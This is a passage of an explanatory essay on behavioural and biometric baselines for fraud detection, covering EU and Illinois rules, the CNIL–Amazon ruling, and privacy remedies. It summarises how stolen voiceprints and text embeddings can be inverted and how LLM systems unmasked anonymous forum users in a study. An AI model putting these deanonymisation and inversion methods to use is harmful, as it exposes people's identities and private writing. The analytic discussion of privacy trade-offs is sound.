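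European data protection authorities welcomed the idea but want the text to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive methods where reasonable, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. France objected that "any data controller could introduce biometric procedures simply because the technology is available", according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). A revised draft limited such checks to cases where they are necessary and proportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The old rules apply until those negotiations finish.

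The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its high-risk biometric category excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as voice login, but its employment category includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. A typing detector could therefore become high-risk if managers started using its logs to judge who works hardest. A deal in May 2026 moved the deadline for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems including biometrics*. The member states gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

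### How long a company may keep the data

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed time limit, but the company must be able to justify the period. Illinois requires companies to destroy biometric data once they have fulfilled the original purpose or within three years of their last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

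A French case shows how the European rule works. Amazon's warehouse workers carried scanners that recorded each item they handled. One indicator flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and two others recorded periods when the scanner was inactive. In December 2023 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's logistics company €32 million. CNIL considered all three unlawful, partly because workers might have to justify every interruption, according to its *Employee monitoring* (2024).

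Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the indicators were lawful. The scanning-speed indicator was meant to find storage errors, and the court found that it didn't force anyone to work at a particular pace. One inactivity indicator responded only after ten minutes of inactivity, and the other covered only the time around scheduled breaks, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains.

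But the court agreed with CNIL that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all the indicators for 31 days. Amazon hadn't shown why it needed every indicator for that long, and CNIL had suggested that weekly totals would be enough to assess and train workers. The court set the fine at €15 million.

The ruling doesn't make 31 days a general limit. Amazon used the data to plan work and assess staff, and a security team might show that it needs a longer record. But it would have to show this for each kind of data, and the possibility that the data might one day help catch a forger is unlikely to be enough.

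### Turning a profile back into a person

A stolen voiceprint can help a thief impersonate its owner, although companies sometimes treat stored profiles as harmless because they are only lists of numbers. A thief who can run the company's software can start with any recording, compare its embedding with the voiceprint, and repeatedly adjust the recording to raise the similarity, bringing it closer to one the verifier will accept. Thebaud and colleagues showed that such attacks can succeed almost every time.

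The thief can't recover the original recording from the voiceprint because most of the detail is gone. Ten seconds of ordinary digital speech takes up about 320,000 bytes, while a voiceprint of 192 numbers takes up less than 1,000. The voiceprint keeps roughly what the encoder uses to tell people apart, so speech made from it may sound only partly like the director and still pass as the director. A face template carries a similar risk.

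Text embeddings can reveal more. A 20-word sentence takes up little more than 100 bytes, less than a typical embedding, so the embedding has room for nearly everything in the sentence. A thief can guess a sentence, embed it, and keep revising the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. An embedding trained to capture only style should reveal less about the content, but training rarely removes all of it. A company that deletes its old emails but keeps their embeddings may therefore still be storing some of their content.

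### Unmasking anonymous writers

An archive of someone's writing can also expose what they have written anonymously. A software company, Machine Zone, sued the unknown author of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. An appeals court ruled that Glassdoor could defend its users' anonymity. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* points out that Machine Zone could have tried comparing the review's writing style with its employees' emails and reports, which it already had.

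The paper gives an example with 17 writers and about 6,500 words of known writing from each. A simple program that counted words like "is" and "that" ranked the real author of a withheld text first, with a probability of about 0.18, three times chance. After software translated the text into German and back, the real author dropped to third.

This was one made-up case, and even its success is worrying. An angry employer might treat the top suspect as guilty, although a probability of 0.18 means that person is probably innocent. In a company of 2,000 people, an authorship test with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 20 employees for each anonymous post.

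Language models can do much more to identify writers by using what they write about as well as how they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles with their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. One model summarised each account's posts, and software found the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. Another model picked the most likely match, and a stronger one checked it and gave a confidence score.

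The researchers searched a pool of about 89,000 accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the system's matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from a famous attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1%.

The researchers also gave an AI agent the anonymised profiles of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web. It correctly named 226, got 25 wrong and cost between $1 and $4 per person. All the users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so people who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify.

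The researchers also tested whether the system could match Reddit users by the films they discussed. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users with one film in common between their two sets of posts and 48.1% of those with ten or more. An archive with years of email would give the system far more details to match. In another test, the researchers split users' comments into two periods at least a year apart, and the system still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. This suggests that an old baseline may still be enough to unmask its owner, even if it can no longer verify them reliably.

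Employers also have an easier search because they have fewer candidates to consider. When Lermen and colleagues reduced the number of candidate accounts from 89,000 to 1,000, the share of people found at 90% precision rose from 55.2% to 68.3%.

A writer can ask a language model to disguise their style. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) reports that the best of four models verified authors with 89% accuracy. After a model disguised the writing, accuracy fell to between 51% and 76%, depending on the model and the kind of text. Another model could partly restore the original style by imitating the author. Disguising style also does not hide the facts that Lermen and colleagues' system relied on. An employee who mentions a rare job, a home town and a broken leg may be easy to identify however they write.

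### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep less data. Someone who sends 33 emails a day accumulates 1,000 in about six weeks and 8,000 in about a working year. Judging by Stringhini and Thonnard's tests of IdentityMailer on baselines of those sizes, a company that deleted email after six weeks would catch nearly as many intruders as one that kept it for a year, but it would challenge its own staff about five times as often. Short retention does less harm for typing, because people's rhythm drifts so quickly that a seven-week-old baseline performs much worse. For video, a company can often delete most of its footage and lose little if it keeps short clips from different days.

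Another option is to store the baseline on the person's own device, so that a thief can't steal everyone's at once. This works well when the director wants to prove their identity, but it doesn't help the clerk check a call from someone who claims to be the director. It can also reduce accuracy. IdentityMailer gave most weight to habits that set a user apart from colleagues, and a phone that holds only the director's email lacks the data to identify those habits. The company could send the phone averages for the whole staff, which would restore some of the lost accuracy.

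Revocable templates are an attempt to make a voiceprint replaceable, like a password. The company scrambles the voiceprint **v** with a secret rotation *R* and stores only *R***v**. It rotates each new recording's embedding **x** in the same way before comparing them. Rotation changes neither lengths nor angles, so

(*R***v** · *R***x**) / (‖*R***v**‖ ‖*R***x**‖) = (**v** · **x**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**x**‖).

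The rotation leaves the similarity score unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. After a breach, the company picks a new rotation and the stolen template stops working. But a thief who also steals *R* can undo the rotation and recover the original template. To prevent a full recovery, the company could randomly compress the template's 192 numbers to 64, but this would typically shift a similarity of 0.6 by about 0.07. That is a serious error when genuine scores run from 0.6 to 0.8 and the verifier's threshold is near the bottom of that range.

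Revoking the template also doesn't change how the director sounds, so if the thief has already made a recording that passes, it will probably pass against the new template too.

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise. Suppose a company adds noise to each stored profile so that any possible result is at most e^ε times as likely for one person as for another. A small ε means strong privacy. If an impostor calls, the chance that the software rejects them when it compares them with the director's profile is then at most e^ε times the chance that it would reject them when comparing them with their own. The second chance is just the false positive rate *f*, so the share of impostors caught, *d*, obeys

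*d* ≤ e^ε · *f*.

The table shows the best possible results with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column shows how often a thief who knows that a stolen profile belongs to one of two people could tell which:

| ε | Impostors caught, at most | Thief identifies the owner, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 3 | 2% | 95% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

No level of differential privacy noise both protects a profile and keeps it useful, because the profile has to identify its owner. Noise that stops a thief from recognising the owner also stops the company from doing so. Differential privacy makes more sense for training a shared encoder on thousands of people, since the encoder doesn't need to retain details about any of them.

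Federated learning also protects training data. The developer sends the model to people's devices, each device improves it using its own data, and the developer collects only the changes to the model. The recordings stay on the devices, though the changes can reveal something about them unless the developer adds noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The finished system still needs a baseline for each person it protects, so federated learning can't replace the other remedies.

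### Who gains and who pays

Baselines can greatly benefit the people who need them. One fraudulent payment can cost a company a large sum, and some victims never recover. Thompson's argument that Voice ID protected taxpayers' data was reasonable when good voice clones were rare. Someone whose bank protected their savings by noticing that a transfer didn't fit their spending history would probably not want the bank to delete that history.

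But this saves only a few people, while everyone enrolled gives up some privacy and risks false alarms. If each of the 1.5 million people who stayed in Voice ID called once a year, and the software wrongly rejected 5% of them, 75,000 people a year would have trouble reaching their tax records.

False alarms also affect some people more than others. In the earlier video example, the director and a colleague both averaged 0.80, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.15. If the company flags everything below 0.70 and the scores follow a bell curve, it will flag about 2% of the director's genuine videos and 25% of the colleague's. Setting each person's cutoff two spreads below their average would equalize the false alarm rates, but the colleague's cutoff would drop to 0.50. A forgery that scored 0.65 would then pass as the colleague but not as the director. People who vary a lot, perhaps because of illness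 or shift work, get either more false alarms or less protection.

Gaps in the training data can add to the unfairness, as they probably did when the face detector CUPID performed poorly on Korean speakers. People for whom a detector works poorly would give up as much privacy as everyone else but get less protection.

### Checks that need no baseline

A callback often does the same job as a voiceprint, and the only personal data it needs is a phone number. If each call takes five minutes, a company that changes the bank details of five suppliers a week would spend 25 minutes a week on callbacks.

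A cryptographic signature from the director's phone is faster when both sides have the right software. A breach of the company's records would reveal only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If a thief steals the phone, the director can cancel the key and create another.

The phone can also check the director's face before it signs, using a template that never leaves the device. The company then gets the benefit of a biometric check without holding any biometric data. The proposed EU exception would favour this kind of arrangement. If companies also have to prefer less intrusive methods where reasonable, callbacks and signatures could make a central store of voiceprints harder to justify.

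These checks can confirm whether a particular person approved a particular request, if that person is reachable or already has a key. They can't show whether an old recording is genuine, and a public figure can't phone everyone who sees a fake video. They also don't help when a fraudster tricks the real customer into approving a payment. A spending history may still help there, and customers give up fairly little extra privacy because the bank has to keep payment records anyway.

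Lost phones are a harder problem because the director has to register a new key without the old one, and a thief who can imitate the director will attack that step. A bank could require customers to bring a passport to a branch, which needs no behavioural baseline but is slow and excludes people who can't travel. If it lets them recover their accounts by voice instead, a thief with a good voice clone can register their own key.
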